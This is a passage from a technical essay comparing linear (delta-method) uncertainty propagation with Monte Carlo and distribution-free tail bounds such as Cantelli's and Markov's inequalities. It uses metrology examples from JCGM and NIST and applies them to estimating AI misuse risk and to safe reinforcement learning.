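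The random error of a Monte Carlo average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so one more correct digit requires a hundred times as many trials. JCGM recommends running the trials in batches of at least 10,000 and adding batches until the results stabilize. Limits far out in the tail need bigger batches, with at least 100,000 trials for a coverage probability of 99.9%. Even so, a million trials of a simple formula took only a few seconds on a personal computer in 2008.

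### Conditions for trusting the linear method

When the formula is linear in its inputs, the first-order variance is exact without further conditions. The interval, however, requires the output's distribution to be close to a normal or t-distribution. This holds if every input is normally distributed, and roughly holds if the output is the sum of many independent inputs of similar size, by the central limit theorem.

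For nonlinear formulas, JCGM adds four more conditions:

- The formula is smooth near the best estimates.
- The inputs that appear in any significant higher-order terms are independent of each other.
- Those inputs follow bell curves.
- The terms that the analyst leaves out are negligible.

The third of these corrects the GUM, which had suggested that symmetric distributions were enough.

The five-factor chain meets the first two conditions and fails the others. A positive factor with a standard deviation equal to its mean cannot follow a bell curve, because 16% of that curve would lie below zero. The omitted terms account for most of the chain's variance, and the output's distribution is also far from a bell curve.

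The chain is an easy case because its variance can be multiplied out by hand. For a realistic formula, JCGM concedes that checking the linear method's conditions would typically be considerably harder than running the Monte Carlo method. This weakens the case for using the linear method to save work on unfamiliar problems.

### A correct variance with the wrong shape

The simplest problem in the supplement is a sum of four independent inputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the standard uncertainty of the sum is exactly 2. If the inputs are normally distributed, both methods give a 95% interval of ±3.92. If their distributions are rectangular, the linear method still gives ±3.92, while the exact answer is ±3.88, a difference that would rarely matter.

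JCGM then gives one of the rectangular inputs a standard deviation of 10. The delta method still gives the exact standard uncertainty, 10.1, but the 95% interval is now ±19.9 by the linear method and ±17.0 by Monte Carlo. That input dominates the sum, which therefore has nearly the same flat shape and hardly any tails. The linear interval is too wide, covering about 99.7% of the distribution instead of 95%.

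The exaggeration grows further into the tail. A normal distribution with this standard deviation gives a 0.1% chance of exceeding 31, although the four inputs can never add up to more than 22.5. A safety case in which one bounded quantity likewise accounts for most of the uncertainty would overstate its risk.

Conversely, the linear method can get the interval about right but the standard uncertainty wrong. JCGM's gauge block problem has nine inputs with five kinds of distribution. Both methods estimate that the block is 838 nanometres longer than its nominal 50 millimetres. The linear method gives a standard uncertainty of 32 nanometres and Monte Carlo gives 36, but their 99% intervals are nearly identical, at 745 to 931 and 745 to 932 nanometres respectively. Agreement between two intervals is therefore weak evidence that the standard uncertainties agree.

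### Mass calibration

A laboratory calibrates a 100-gram weight by balancing it against a reference weight in air. Air buoys up both weights, but the less dense one more. The formula corrects for this with a term that multiplies the difference between the actual and standard air densities by the difference between the reciprocals of the two weights' densities.

In JCGM's version of the problem, the best estimate of both differences is zero. The slope with respect to each density is therefore also zero, so the delta method ignores the uncertainty in all three densities. It gives a standard uncertainty of 0.054 mg, while Monte Carlo gives 0.075 mg, which is 40% larger. The delta method omits a product of two deviations, as it omits such products in the five-factor chain. This product has a standard deviation of about 0.052 mg, nearly as large as the delta method's total of 0.054 mg.

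Adding the second-order terms raises the standard uncertainty to 0.075 mg and widens the 95% interval from 1.129 to 1.340 mg above nominal to 1.087 to 1.381 mg, close to the Monte Carlo interval of 1.083 to 1.383 mg. Second-order terms are enough here, though not in the five-factor chain, because the term that the first-order calculation omits involves only two inputs at a time.

Sousa, Ribeiro and colleagues (2007), in *The relevance of using a monte carlo method to evaluate uncertainty*, repeated the calculation and got the same figures, but they considered the uncertainty about the weight's density (plus or minus 1,000 kg per cubic metre) perhaps unrealistically high. When they used data from a real calibration, where that uncertainty was a tenth as large, the linear and Monte Carlo results were comparable. The formula was the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from the formula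 alone whether the linear method is safe. The researchers still highly recommend a Monte Carlo check.

### The power meter

The third problem is the most instructive for small risks. A microwave power meter reflects a small fraction of the signal that reaches it. This fraction is $X_1^2 + X_2^2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two components of the reflection, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.005. Bich and Pennecchi used the same sum of squares to show that the delta method gives 0 ± 0 at a flat point. JCGM also calculated intervals for it, using three estimates of $X_1$ and keeping the estimate of $X_2$ at zero. All intervals below are at the 95% level and in millionths, and the last column is for a correlation of 0.9 between the two components.

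| Estimate of $X_1$ | Linear, first order | Linear, second order | Monte Carlo | Monte Carlo, correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | −98 to 98 | 0 to 150 | 0 to 185 |
| 0.010 | −96 to 296 | −119 to 319 | 0 to 367 | 13 to 398 |
| 0.050 | 1,520 to 3,480 | 1,515 to 3,485 | 1,590 to 3,543 | 1,628 to 3,555 |

In the first row, the second-order calculation gives the correct standard uncertainty, 50 millionths. Adding terms to the Taylor series could not improve the result, because the formula has no terms beyond second order. The interval is still wrong, because half of it lies below zero, although a sum of squares cannot be negative, and the true value exceeds its upper end about 14% of the time. JCGM concludes that no bell curve, however the analyst obtains it, could adequately represent this distribution.

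Part of the error comes from centring the interval on zero, which JCGM's recent amendment would correct. Centring it on 50 instead gives an interval of −48 to 148, with an upper end close to the correct 150. This agreement does not extend to rarer events, because the true distribution is exponential and has a long right tail. A bell curve with the correct mean and variance puts the 0.1% limit at about 205, but the true value exceeds that limit 1.7% of the time, seventeen times as often as intended.

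The first row's estimate of zero corresponds to a well-matched meter, which is what the engineer is trying to build, and JCGM places it in the centre of the region of interest. AI developers also aim for zero, since they want safeguards that nobody gets past.

Correlation between the inputs raises the true standard uncertainty at the first setting from 50 to 67 millionths, but it does not change the first-order result at any of the three settings. The first-order formula multiplies the covariance by the slopes with respect to both inputs, and the slope with respect to $X_2$ is zero. The GUM has no second-order formula for correlated inputs, so an analyst who wants to include the correlation has to use another method. JCGM suggests that engineers who find it hard to quantify the correlation repeat the calculation with several trial values. Developers who are unsure how strongly a public jailbreak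 would link the factors in their own risk estimate could do the same.

### Why a software check can miss the error

JCGM warns about software that uses the first-order formula. Suppose a laboratory tests such a program with $X_1$ at 0.050, where the linear and Monte Carlo results are close. The program passes, and the laboratory then uses it on well-matched meters.

When the estimate is exactly zero, the program reports an uncertainty of zero, and most people would notice the error. But when the estimate is 0.002, it reports 4 ± 20 millionths, and the correct answer is 54 ± 54. Someone who doesn't already know roughly what to expect would have no reason to doubt 4 ± 20, and the earlier test did not reveal the problem.

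A safety team could easily repeat this mistake by checking a risk spreadsheet on an older model, where jailbreak success rates are high and well measured, and then applying it to a new model with success rates near zero. The check should use inputs like those in the final estimate, including the smallest means and the largest uncertainties.

### A ratio with an uncertain denominator

The Uncertainty Machine, a program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies both linear and Monte Carlo propagation to any formula the user enters. Its manual, *Uncertainty Machine* (Lafarge and Possolo, 2013), works through the ratio ab/c, where a has mean 32 and standard deviation 0.5, b has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.025, and c has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3. The distribution of c is a symmetric triangle with a minimum of about 0.27, so the ratio cannot become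 extremely large through division by a number near zero.

The linear method gives an estimate of 28.8 with a standard uncertainty of 8.7. Monte Carlo gives a mean of 32.2, a standard deviation of 12.5 and a 95% interval of 18 to 67. Lafarge and Possolo's linear interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard uncertainties, runs from 11.4 to 46.2 and contains only 88% of the Monte Carlo outputs.

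The 88% understates the problem for anyone interested in high values. The ratio almost never drops below 15, so the bottom of the linear interval is almost empty and practically all of the missing 12% lies above the top. If the ratio were a risk, and a developer used 46.2 as a limit that it should exceed about 2.5% of the time, it would exceed that limit nearly five times as often.

The two methods disagree here because one input, the denominator, has a coefficient of variation of 0.3. It accounts for 99% of the first-order variance, while a and b are known to within 3%. In another of NIST's examples, the resistance of a circuit element is a voltage divided by a current and multiplied by a cosine. This formula is at least as nonlinear, but both methods give 127.732 ± 0.07 ohms because the uncertainty of every input is below 0.1%.

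Intervals like these have a reasonable defence. Possolo (2015), in *Simple Guide for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results*, notes that an estimate plus or minus two standard uncertainties often covers about 95%, even when the distribution is markedly skewed. The rule holds up well in the two skewed examples above when the mean and standard deviation are correct, covering 95.0% for the well-matched power meter and about 94.8% for the ratio.

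However, the remaining 5% lies entirely above the interval in both examples. This may not matter to a metrologist who wants a two-sided interval, but a safety case needs an upper limit, and someone who reads the top of such an interval as a 2.5% limit will be wrong twice as often as they think. Possolo also recommends using the Monte Carlo results whenever the two methods differ significantly for the purpose at hand.

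### The validation test

JCGM does not leave "differ significantly" to taste. It recommends running both methods in any case of doubt and comparing the ends of the two intervals:

1. Decide how many digits of the standard uncertainty are meaningful, usually one or two.
2. Take half a unit in the last of those digits as the tolerance. For a standard uncertainty of 0.08 mg, with one meaningful digit, the tolerance is 0.005 mg.
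3. Calculate a coverage interval by the linear method.
4. Calculate the same interval by Monte Carlo, with enough trials to make it accurate to a fifth of the tolerance.
5. Compare the two lower ends and the two upper ends. The linear method passes if neither difference is larger than the tolerance.

In the mass calibration, the ends of the first-order interval are off by 0.045 and 0.043 mg, so it fails. The ends of the second-order interval are off by 0.004 and 0.002 mg, so it passes. If the linear method passes on one problem, JCGM allows the laboratory to use it on sufficiently similar problems without repeating the simulation.

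Whether the linear method passes depends on how many significant digits the analyst wants. For the sum with one dominant input, two digits give a tolerance of 0.5, and the method fails because the ends of its interval are off by almost 3. One digit gives a tolerance of 5, so the method passes, and ±19.9 and ±17.0 both round to ±20. In borderline cases, the result can also change from run to run. For the sum of four equal rectangular inputs, the linear method passed against one simulation and failed against the next.

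The most important restriction is that a pass applies only to the coverage probability tested. This is not a serious problem for a laboratory that always reports 95% intervals. But if a developer validates a 5% limit and then quotes a 0.1% limit from the same mean and variance, the 0.1% limit has not been validated.

### The comparison applied to the five-factor chain

If the five factors are lognormal, their product is also lognormal, so its limits can be calculated exactly without simulation. The linear method, with the delta variance evaluated at the means, gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.24. All the limits in the table are multiples of the chain's mean.

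| Intended chance of exceeding the limit | Linear limit | Correct limit | Actual chance of exceeding the linear limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 | 1.9 | 4.9% |
| 5% | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.9% |
| 1% | 6.2 | 13.4 | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 56 | 2.1% |
| 0.01% | 9.3 | 180 | 1.7% |

The linear limit is slightly too high at 5%, because of the offsetting errors described earlier. At 0.1% it is a seventh of the correct limit, so the chain exceeds it about twenty times as often as intended.

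Between the second row and the last, the nominal chance of exceeding the limit falls by a factor of 500, but the actual chance (last column) falls only from 3.9% to 1.7%. Each extra standard deviation adds 2.24 to the linear limit, while the tail of the chain's distribution extends into the hundreds. A developer who reports 9.3 as a one-in-ten-thousand limit is therefore reporting roughly a one-in-sixty limit.

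The chain fails JCGM's test at a coverage probability of 95%. The linear interval is −3.4 to 5.4 and the correct one is 0.005 to 6.8, so both endpoints differ by more than the tolerance, which is 0.5 even with only one meaningful digit. But a safety team might compare only the upper limits, which are what it reports. At an intended exceedance probability of 4%, the linear limit is 4.9 and the correct limit is 4.6, a difference within the tolerance. At about 3.6%, the limits are equal and would pass with any number of meaningful digits, even though the delta variance is far too small.

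The bell curve gives wrong limits even with the correct variance. With the true standard deviation of 5.57, the 5% limit rises to 10.2, far above the correct 3.8. The 0.1% limit rises to 18.2, which the chain still exceeds more than six times as often as it should. Correcting the variance makes the 5% limit worse because it removes one of two errors that were offsetting each other.

Monte Carlo finds the correct limits, at least down to moderately small probabilities. With a million trials, the random error is about 0.015 for the 5% limit and about 1 for the 0.1% limit, whose true value is 56.

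The standard uncertainty of this chain settles more slowly than the ends of the interval. JCGM remarks that the estimate and its standard uncertainty generally settle considerably faster than the ends, which is sensible advice for most measurements. In this chain, however, half of the mean square comes from outcomes more than 181 times the mean, which occur about once in 10,000 trials. Even after a million trials, the variance estimate has a standard error of about 33, compared with a true variance of 31, and most runs will underestimate the variance.

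An analyst who has simulated the chain should therefore read the limits directly off the sorted outputs. Setting them at the simulated mean plus some number of standard deviations would replace reliable quantiles with limits based on an unreliable mean and variance.

### Why metrologists still use the linear method

Metrologists still use the linear method, despite examples like these in their own guidance. In *Good practice in evaluating measurement uncertainty*, van der Veen, Cox and colleagues (2021) report that calibration and testing laboratories use the first-order law for the "vast majority" of their evaluations. Sousa and colleagues write that most fields of metrology accept the GUM's approach as adequate. In the supplement itself, JCGM keeps that approach as the primary one wherever an analyst can show that it applies.

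There are good reasons to use the linear method. Many measurement formulas are sums and differences, for which the first-order variance is exact. Possolo gives the example of weighing a powder by subtracting the mass of an empty container, where the linear method, Monte Carlo and probability theory all give the same answer. Other formulas are curved, but the inputs are so precise that the formulas are nearly linear over the range that matters. For example, the standard uncertainty of the gauge block is less than a millionth of its length. The linear method also shows how much each input contributes to the total uncertainty, which helps a laboratory decide what to measure better.

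Convenience is a weaker argument for linear propagation than it used to be. Van der Veen and colleagues observe that laboratory staff and researchers often lack the skills to calculate the partial derivatives it requires, whereas Monte Carlo needs only a formula and the input distributions.

JCGM lists problems suited to Monte Carlo, including those where the uncertainty is about as large as the estimate, the inputs have asymmetric distributions, the output does not follow a bell curve, or some inputs contribute much more uncertainty than others. JCGM wrote the list for measurements, but it also describes AI risk estimates fairly well. The number of would-be attackers cannot be negative but might be several times the best guess, so its distribution is asymmetric. That number may also be far more uncertain than a success rate measured by a red team. In the five-factor chain, every uncertainty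 is at least as large as the estimate.

Two further differences make the linear method riskier for AI. Metrologists mostly report 95% intervals, and occasionally 99%, so they seldom rely on the far tails, where assuming a normal distribution causes the most error. A developer who argues that a catastrophe is very unlikely may need a limit that is exceeded much more rarely. A laboratory can also measure a reference standard to see whether its stated uncertainty is realistic, but a developer has no known rate of catastrophes to check an estimate against.

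For a product like the chain, Monte Carlo should be the default, with the linear method used at most as a rough first check. Monte Carlo cannot correct a wrong formula or badly chosen input distributions, but it requires the analyst to write those distributions down. The linear method appears to assume less because it needs only two numbers per input, but its last step assumes a bell curve. An analyst unwilling to assume any distribution shape would have to replace that step with something like Cantelli's inequality.

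## Distribution-free tail bounds

Cantelli's inequality belongs to a family of distribution-free tail bounds. Each bound puts an upper limit on the probability that a quantity exceeds a threshold, and the limit holds for every distribution with a given mean, or with a given mean and variance. These limits are much higher than the probabilities calculated by assuming a normal distribution.

### Markov, Chebyshev and Cantelli

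Markov's inequality needs only the mean μ of a quantity that can't be negative:

$$P(X \ge a) \le \frac{\mu}{a}$$

A nonnegative quantity has at most a 10% chance of reaching ten times its mean. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) explains this with a lump of play-dough on a seesaw that balances at the mean. The amount of dough at or beyond a point a above the mean is greatest when that dough sits exactly at a, where it has the least leverage, and the rest sits at zero, where it has the most leverage on the other side.

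Chebyshev's inequality uses the standard deviation σ as well, and covers deviations in both directions:

$$P(|X - \mu| \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{k^2}$$

Cantelli's inequality covers upward deviations alone, and is slightly tighter:

$$P(X \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1 + k^2}$$

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a short proof. Let Z be the number of standard deviations by which X lies above its mean, so Z has mean 0 and variance 1.

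1. The average of (1 + kZ)² is 1 + k², because Z averages 0 and Z² averages 1.
2. Whenever Z is at least k, (1 + kZ)² is at least (1 + k²)².
3. Those outcomes therefore contribute at least (1 + k²)² × P(Z ≥ k) to an average of 1 + k². Dividing by (1 + k²)² gives the inequality.

Only one distribution reaches the bound for a given k. It puts Z at k with probability 1/(1 + k²) and at −1/k otherwise. For a 5% limit, the quantity has a 5% chance of being 4.36 standard deviations above its mean and a 95% chance of being 0.23 standard deviations below it. This distribution would be strange for the length of a metal block but is less strange for AI misuse, where an analyst might be 95% sure that nobody has a way around the safeguards and think that the risk is far higher if somebody does.

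### The price in standard deviations

The table gives the number of standard deviations an analyst has to add to the mean.

| Intended chance of exceeding the limit | Cantelli | Bell curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.36 | 1.64 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 2.33 | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 3.09 | 10 |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 4.75 | 210 |

Gray, Ferson and colleagues (2022) make the same comparison the other way round in *Distribution-free risk analysis*. If values follow a normal distribution, the chance of one falling at least five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be as high as 1 in 26. They doubt that any engineer would be happy with that, even for the razor burn guard on an electric shaver.

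Banking has a precedent for using such wide margins. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (Barrieu and Scandolo, 2013) describes a rule that started from the ten-day loss that a bank's own model gave a 1% chance of exceeding. The bank averaged this figure over 60 days and multiplied the average by at least 3. The regulator could raise the multiplier to 4 if the model had predicted poorly in the past. One justification is that Chebyshev's limit is roughly three to four times the bell-curve limit when the intended chance of exceeding the limit is between 1% and 5%. The last row of the table shows that a multiplier of 3 or 4 is too small for rarer events.

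### Limits from approximate moments

Cantelli's bound is guaranteed only when it is calculated from the true mean and variance. With approximate moments, it may still hold, but only if the actual distribution is far enough from the worst case to make up for the error.

For the five-factor chain, the bound can hold or fail. The next table uses the delta method's mean and standard deviation, which are 1 ± 2.24 when the analyst expands at the factors' means and 0.18 ± 0.56 at their medians. The factors are lognormal, and all limits are multiples of the chain's true mean.

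| Intended chance | Limit from means | Actual chance | Limit from medians | Actual chance | Correct limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.7 | 1.4% | 2.6 | 7.4% | 3.8 |
| 1% | 23.2 | 0.44% | 5.7 | 3.1% | 13.4 |
| 0.1% | 72 | 0.06% | 17.8 | 0.66% | 56 |
| One in a million | 2,237 | 0.2 in a million | 559 | 7.5 in a million | 1,232 |

Expanding at the means gives a variance of 5, while the true variance is 31. Every limit in that column still holds because Cantelli's inequality is loose enough to make up for the error. At 0.1%, for example, the limit is 72 and the correct value is 56.

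But this success depends on the lognormal shape, which the analyst was not supposed to assume. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be practically zero or about twice its mean. Each factor still has a mean of 1 and a coefficient of variation of 1, so the delta method still gives 1 ± 2.24 and a 1% limit of 23.2. The product is now about 32 if all five factors are high and practically zero otherwise. All five are high one time in 32, so the product exceeds the "1%" limit 3.1% of the time.

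With the true standard deviation of 5.57, the 1% limit would be 56, and this version of the chain could never exceed it. This version is the worst case for Cantelli's inequality because it meets the bound exactly at 32. That value lies √31 standard deviations above the mean, where the bound is 1/32.

If the estimated mean is right but the estimated variance is too small by some factor, the true exceedance probability can be up to about that factor times the intended one. The factor for the chain is 6.2, so a limit intended for 1% guarantees only 5.9%, and one intended for 5% guarantees only 25%. An analyst who has some idea of how much the delta method understates the variance could report those weaker guarantees.

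Expanding at the medians makes the mean too low as well, and the slack no longer covers the combined error. The 5% limit is 2.6, and the chain exceeds it 7.4% of the time, even with well-behaved lognormal factors. The chain exceeds the 0.1% limit more than six times as often as intended. If the experts gave their single most likely values instead, the 5% limit would be 0.16, and the chain would exceed it 52% of the time.

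The power meter's reflected fraction, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, gives another failure, caused by a flat point rather than a bad choice of best guess. An example is $x_1 = 0.0025$ and $x_2 = 0$, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.005.

1. The delta method gives 6.25 ± 25 millionths.
2. The 5% Cantelli limit is 6.25 + 4.36 × 25, or 115 millionths.
3. The true fraction exceeds this limit about 13% of the time. The correct 5% limit is 168 millionths.

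The failure gets worse as the meter improves. At $x_1 = 0.005$, the fraction exceeds the 5% limit only 3.3% of the time, which is safe, but at $x_1 = 0.001$ it exceeds the limit 42% of the time. At $x_1 = 0$, the delta method gives 0 ± 0, so the limit is zero for any k and the fraction always exceeds it.

### Getting the moments right

The obvious repair is to use moments in Cantelli's inequality that are exact or err on the safe side. This is easy for the power meter. The true moments at $x_1 = 0.0025$ are 56 ± 56 millionths, so the 5% limit rises from 115 to 300 millionths, and the fraction exceeds that limit about 0.5% of the time.

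For a product of two independent quantities, Gray and colleagues list an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{Var}[XY] = \mu_X^2\,\sigma_Y^2 + \mu_Y^2\,\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_X^2\,\sigma_Y^2$$

The delta method drops the last term. An analyst can keep it, multiply in the chain's factors one at a time, and get the exact variance of 31 in four lines of a spreadsheet, so there is no good reason to use the delta method on a product of independent factors. With that variance, the 5% limit is 25 times the mean, while the correct value is 3.8 times the mean if the factors are lognormal.

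For other formulas, Gray and colleagues calculate intervals that are certain to contain the true mean and variance. In one example, a quantity lies between 10 and 30 with mean 15 and variance 3. Its logarithm must then have a mean between 2.699 and 2.704 and a variance between 0.006 and 0.020. The first-order delta method gives a mean of 2.708, slightly above the interval for the mean. Putting the upper end of each interval into Cantelli's inequality preserves the guarantee, because the limit increases with both the mean and the variance.

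Their intervals also do not require independence, an assumption they call "very widely abused in risk analysis", but are much wider without it. If nothing is known about how two of the chain's factors depend on each other, the mean of their product can be anything from 0 to 2. A public jailbreak would push the mean towards 2.

### What a single peak buys

Cantelli's worst case has two separate lumps of probability. If the analyst is willing to assume that the output's distribution has a single peak, the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality multiplies the bound by 4/9. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives the one-sided version:

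$$P(X \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{4}{9(1 + k^2)} \quad \text{for } k \ge \sqrt{5/3}$$

A 5% limit now needs 2.81 standard deviations instead of 4.36, and a 1% limit needs 6.59 instead of 9.95. For rare events the reduction is about a third, so a one-in-a-million limit still needs 667 standard deviations. The worst case for the 5% limit puts 85% of the probability at one point just below the mean and spreads the other 15% evenly from that point to 4.4 standard deviations above the mean.

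The lognormal chain does have a single peak, but the single-peak limit is still too low when it is computed from the delta method's moments at the means. For a 0.1% exceedance probability, it gives 48 times the mean, while the correct limit is 56. The chain exceeds 48 about 0.13% of the time. The Cantelli limit of 72 holds only because that inequality is loose enough to offset the error in the approximate moments. Using a sharper inequality without first correcting the variance can therefore produce a limit that is too low.

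The single-peak assumption also has to be true of the output, and it isn't always natural for AI. If safeguards either all hold or all fail together, an analyst's distribution for the risk may well have one peak near zero and another far above it. Ion and colleagues, whose interest came from quality control in manufacturing, call a single peak "very natural" in several practical applications. A developer would have to argue for the assumption case by case.

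### What a known range buys

Risks can't be negative, and using this fact can tighten a tail bound considerably. The best bound from the mean μ and variance σ² is then Markov's for thresholds below μ + σ²/μ and Cantelli's for thresholds above it. With the chain's true moments, the switch occurs at 32 times the mean.

The 5% limit falls below the point where Cantelli's inequality becomes tighter than Markov's. Markov's inequality puts the limit at 20 times the mean, lower than Cantelli's 25, even though it ignores the variance. The chain's mean also needs no approximation. Markov's limit is crude, but it holds for every version of the chain and takes one line to check. At 1%, Markov's limit is 100 times the mean and Cantelli's is 56, so using the variance gives a tighter limit.

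Markov's inequality can also fail when the mean it uses is wrong. Using the product of the medians as the mean gives a 5% upper bound on the probability of exceeding 20 times that product. That threshold is only 3.5 times the true mean, and the lognormal chain exceeds it 5.4% of the time.

A known maximum adds much less. Gray and colleagues derive the best possible bounds for a quantity whose minimum, maximum, mean and variance are all known, a case they had not seen published before. Take a probability with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The chance that it is 3% or more is at most 50% by Cantelli's inequality, 33.3% by Markov's, and 32.7% by the bound that uses all four values. For thresholds from 5% to 100%, knowing the maximum makes no difference. Gray and colleagues concede that the improvement falls in the parts of the distribution that matter least to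 risk analysis.

### Optimal uncertainty quantification

Analysts often know things that textbook inequalities can't use, such as the formula itself or the range of each input. Owhadi and colleagues propose a general method, optimal uncertainty quantification, for using whatever is known. The analyst writes down every assumption, considers all the formulas and distributions that satisfy them, and searches for the combination with the highest probability of failure. That maximum is the best possible bound for the stated information. Although there are infinitely many distributions, the researchers prove that for many problems it is enough to try those that put all their probability on a few points.

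Their main example is a steel ball less than 2 mm across, fired at a steel plate. Failure means the ball doesn't go through. The plate's thickness and the ball's angle and speed are independent and lie in known ranges, and the mean hole area is at least 5.5 square millimetres.

- A standard textbook inequality, which uses the average hole size and the most that each input can change it, gives a failure probability of at most 66.4%.
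- The best possible bound from the same information is 43.7%.
- If the formula for the hole size is known as well, a computer search puts the bound at 37.9%.

More than half of the improvement over the textbook result requires no new facts about the ball or the plate. The search also shows which uncertainty matters. In the worst case, the plate is at its thickest 37.9% of the time and at its thinnest otherwise, and the ball travels at the highest speed at which the thickest plate still stops it. Learning more about the thickness would probably lower the bound, but learning more about the largest possible angle would not. A developer could use the same kind of search to decide which factor in a misuse estimate to measure next.

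Owhadi and colleagues sort the results into three verdicts. A system passes if even the worst case meets the safety standard and fails if even the best case does not. Otherwise, the analyst lacks the information to decide.

Suppose the standard allows a 5% chance that the five-factor chain reaches some threshold, and the analyst knows only that the factors are independent and positive, with means and standard deviations of 1. If the threshold is 20 times the mean, Markov's inequality shows that the system passes. If it is 10 times the mean, the analyst can't tell whether the system passes. Lognormal factors would reach that threshold 1.5% of the time. But each factor could instead be 1.585 with probability 63% and almost zero otherwise, except for a tiny chance of a value large enough to bring its variance up to 1. The product would then reach the threshold about 10% of the time.

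The system can never be shown to be unsafe from this information, however low the threshold. In the version where each factor is either practically zero or about 2, the product is close to zero 31 times out of 32, so the chance of reaching any fixed threshold is only 3.1%. A regulator whose standard was "not shown to be unsafe" would have to pass every system whose risk took this form.

### Infinite and unstable variances

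Chebyshev's and Cantelli's inequalities require a finite variance, which some quantities lack, such as a ratio with a normally distributed denominator. Gray and colleagues dismiss this problem. They argue that every quantity in a real risk analysis is bounded, just as human body weight is, and that a bounded quantity always has a finite variance.

Harm has some maximum, so its variance is finite, but the variance may depend almost entirely on where the analyst puts that maximum. Suppose the harm from an incident is at least 1 unit, and the chance that it exceeds x units falls as $x^{-1.5}$. If the analyst cuts the distribution off at 10,000 units, the standard deviation is 17 and the 5% Cantelli limit is 77. If the cutoff is 100 million, the standard deviation is 173 and the limit is 758. The correct 5% limit is 7.4 in both cases. So a guess about the most extreme possible harm changes the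 Cantelli limit tenfold but has practically no effect on the correct one. Markov's inequality, which needs only the mean, gives about 60 with either cutoff.

### Very small probabilities

The acceptable probability of failure varies widely between industries. Owhadi and colleagues cite limits of 5% for the collapse of soil embankments in surface mining and one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic event in aviation. To meet these limits using Cantelli's inequality, the mean must be 4.36 standard deviations from the failure threshold in mining and about 31,600 in aviation.

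For a probability, such limits quickly become meaningless. In the earlier example, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the 0.1% limit is already 64%. The limit for one in a million is 2,000%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

How much this matters depends on the quantity being bounded. If a developer is uncertain about an expected rate of incidents, a safety case may only need a limit that the rate has at most a 5% or 1% chance of exceeding. If the quantity is the total harm in a year, and exceeding the limit would be a catastrophe, a 5% chance is far too high. A mean and a variance can't guarantee a much lower chance unless the limit is hundreds or thousands of standard deviations from the mean.

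### How bad an exceedance is

A 5% limit gives the chance of a bad outcome but not its size. Two systems can have the same limit even if one exceeds it slightly in its worst cases and the other exceeds it a hundredfold. Financial analysts therefore often use the expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

Barrieu and Scandolo point out that if the mean and variance are correct, the best possible bound on the expected shortfall is the same as the Cantelli limit. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes therefore can't lie more than 4.36 standard deviations above the mean. Analysts who derive a bound from Chebyshev's inequality instead get 8.94, about twice the best possible bound. A Cantelli limit thus also bounds the average severity of the worst outcomes, although a single outcome can still be far worse.

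This stronger reading is also more sensitive to errors in the moments. For the lognormal chain, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes is 11.7 times the mean. The Cantelli limit from the true moments is 25, well above that average, but the limit from the delta method's moments at the means is only 10.7. That limit was still safe as a bound on individual outcomes, since the chain exceeds it only 1.4% of the time. At 0.1% the gap is larger, with a delta-method limit of 72 and a worst-case average of 110.

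### Cantelli limits in reinforcement learning and robotics

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* introduces Canary, a training method meant to keep the chance that an agent's total cost exceeds a set limit below 2%. Rare violations give a learning algorithm very little to learn from. The mean and variance of the cost can be estimated from every run, so they provide a usable training signal even when the permitted chance is tiny.

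The paper tests Canary on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs each. A four-legged walker has to save its battery, a robot has to steer around hazards, and an agent has to cross a frozen lake. In 82 of the 90 runs, the average violation rate over the second half of training was below 2%.

That is a good result, but Cantelli's inequality did not guarantee it for two of the tasks. Every run with the walker and the hazard-avoiding robot ended somewhat outside the Cantelli constraint. The mean cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations from the limit for the walker and 5.0 for the robot, where the inequality allows violation rates of up to 2.6% and 3.8%. The actual rates averaged 0.2% and 1.1%. As with the chain expanded at the means, the result depended on the bound being loose. Assuming a normal distribution would have produced a far larger error in the other direction, with a predicted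 violation rate for the walker about two million times too low.

Canary's caution reduces its reward. Its walker earned a reward of 81, while a standard method earned 203 but missed the 2% target, with a rate of 3%. On the hazard task, a rival method based on expected shortfall kept as many runs below 2% as Canary did and earned about 60% more reward.

Canary also includes a theorem about how far one training update can violate the constraint. The theorem assumes that costs are bounded and leaves out the error from estimating the moments on a finite number of runs. That estimation error is what caused the failures in the examples above.

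In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) use Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities to keep a robot inside a safe region, and test their controllers on a four-legged robot. At each step, the controller picks an action for which the mean safety margin is large enough relative to its standard deviation. The guarantee assumes the moments are known and covers a fixed number of steps. A robot subject to unbounded disturbances is certain to leave the safe region eventually, so no controller could guarantee its safety forever.

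The required margin grows with the number of steps. To keep the total chance of failure below 5% over 100 steps, each step's chance of failure must be limited to about 0.05%, which requires a mean margin of 44 standard deviations. Over 1,000 steps, the required mean margin is 140 standard deviations. The margin would grow in the same way for an AI system that faces thousands of misuse attempts if its developer tried to bound each attempt separately.

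When the moments are unknown, Mestres and colleagues use a recorded sample of disturbances instead. The guarantee then involves a second probability, the chance that the sample was misleading.

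## Moments estimated from test results

The calculations so far took the mean and variance of each input as given, but for some factors a developer can estimate them by running the system many times and counting the failures. This may not be more reliable than asking experts, because the failures that matter most are rare and the usual variance formula is least accurate when a test produces few failures or none.

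### Tests without a failure

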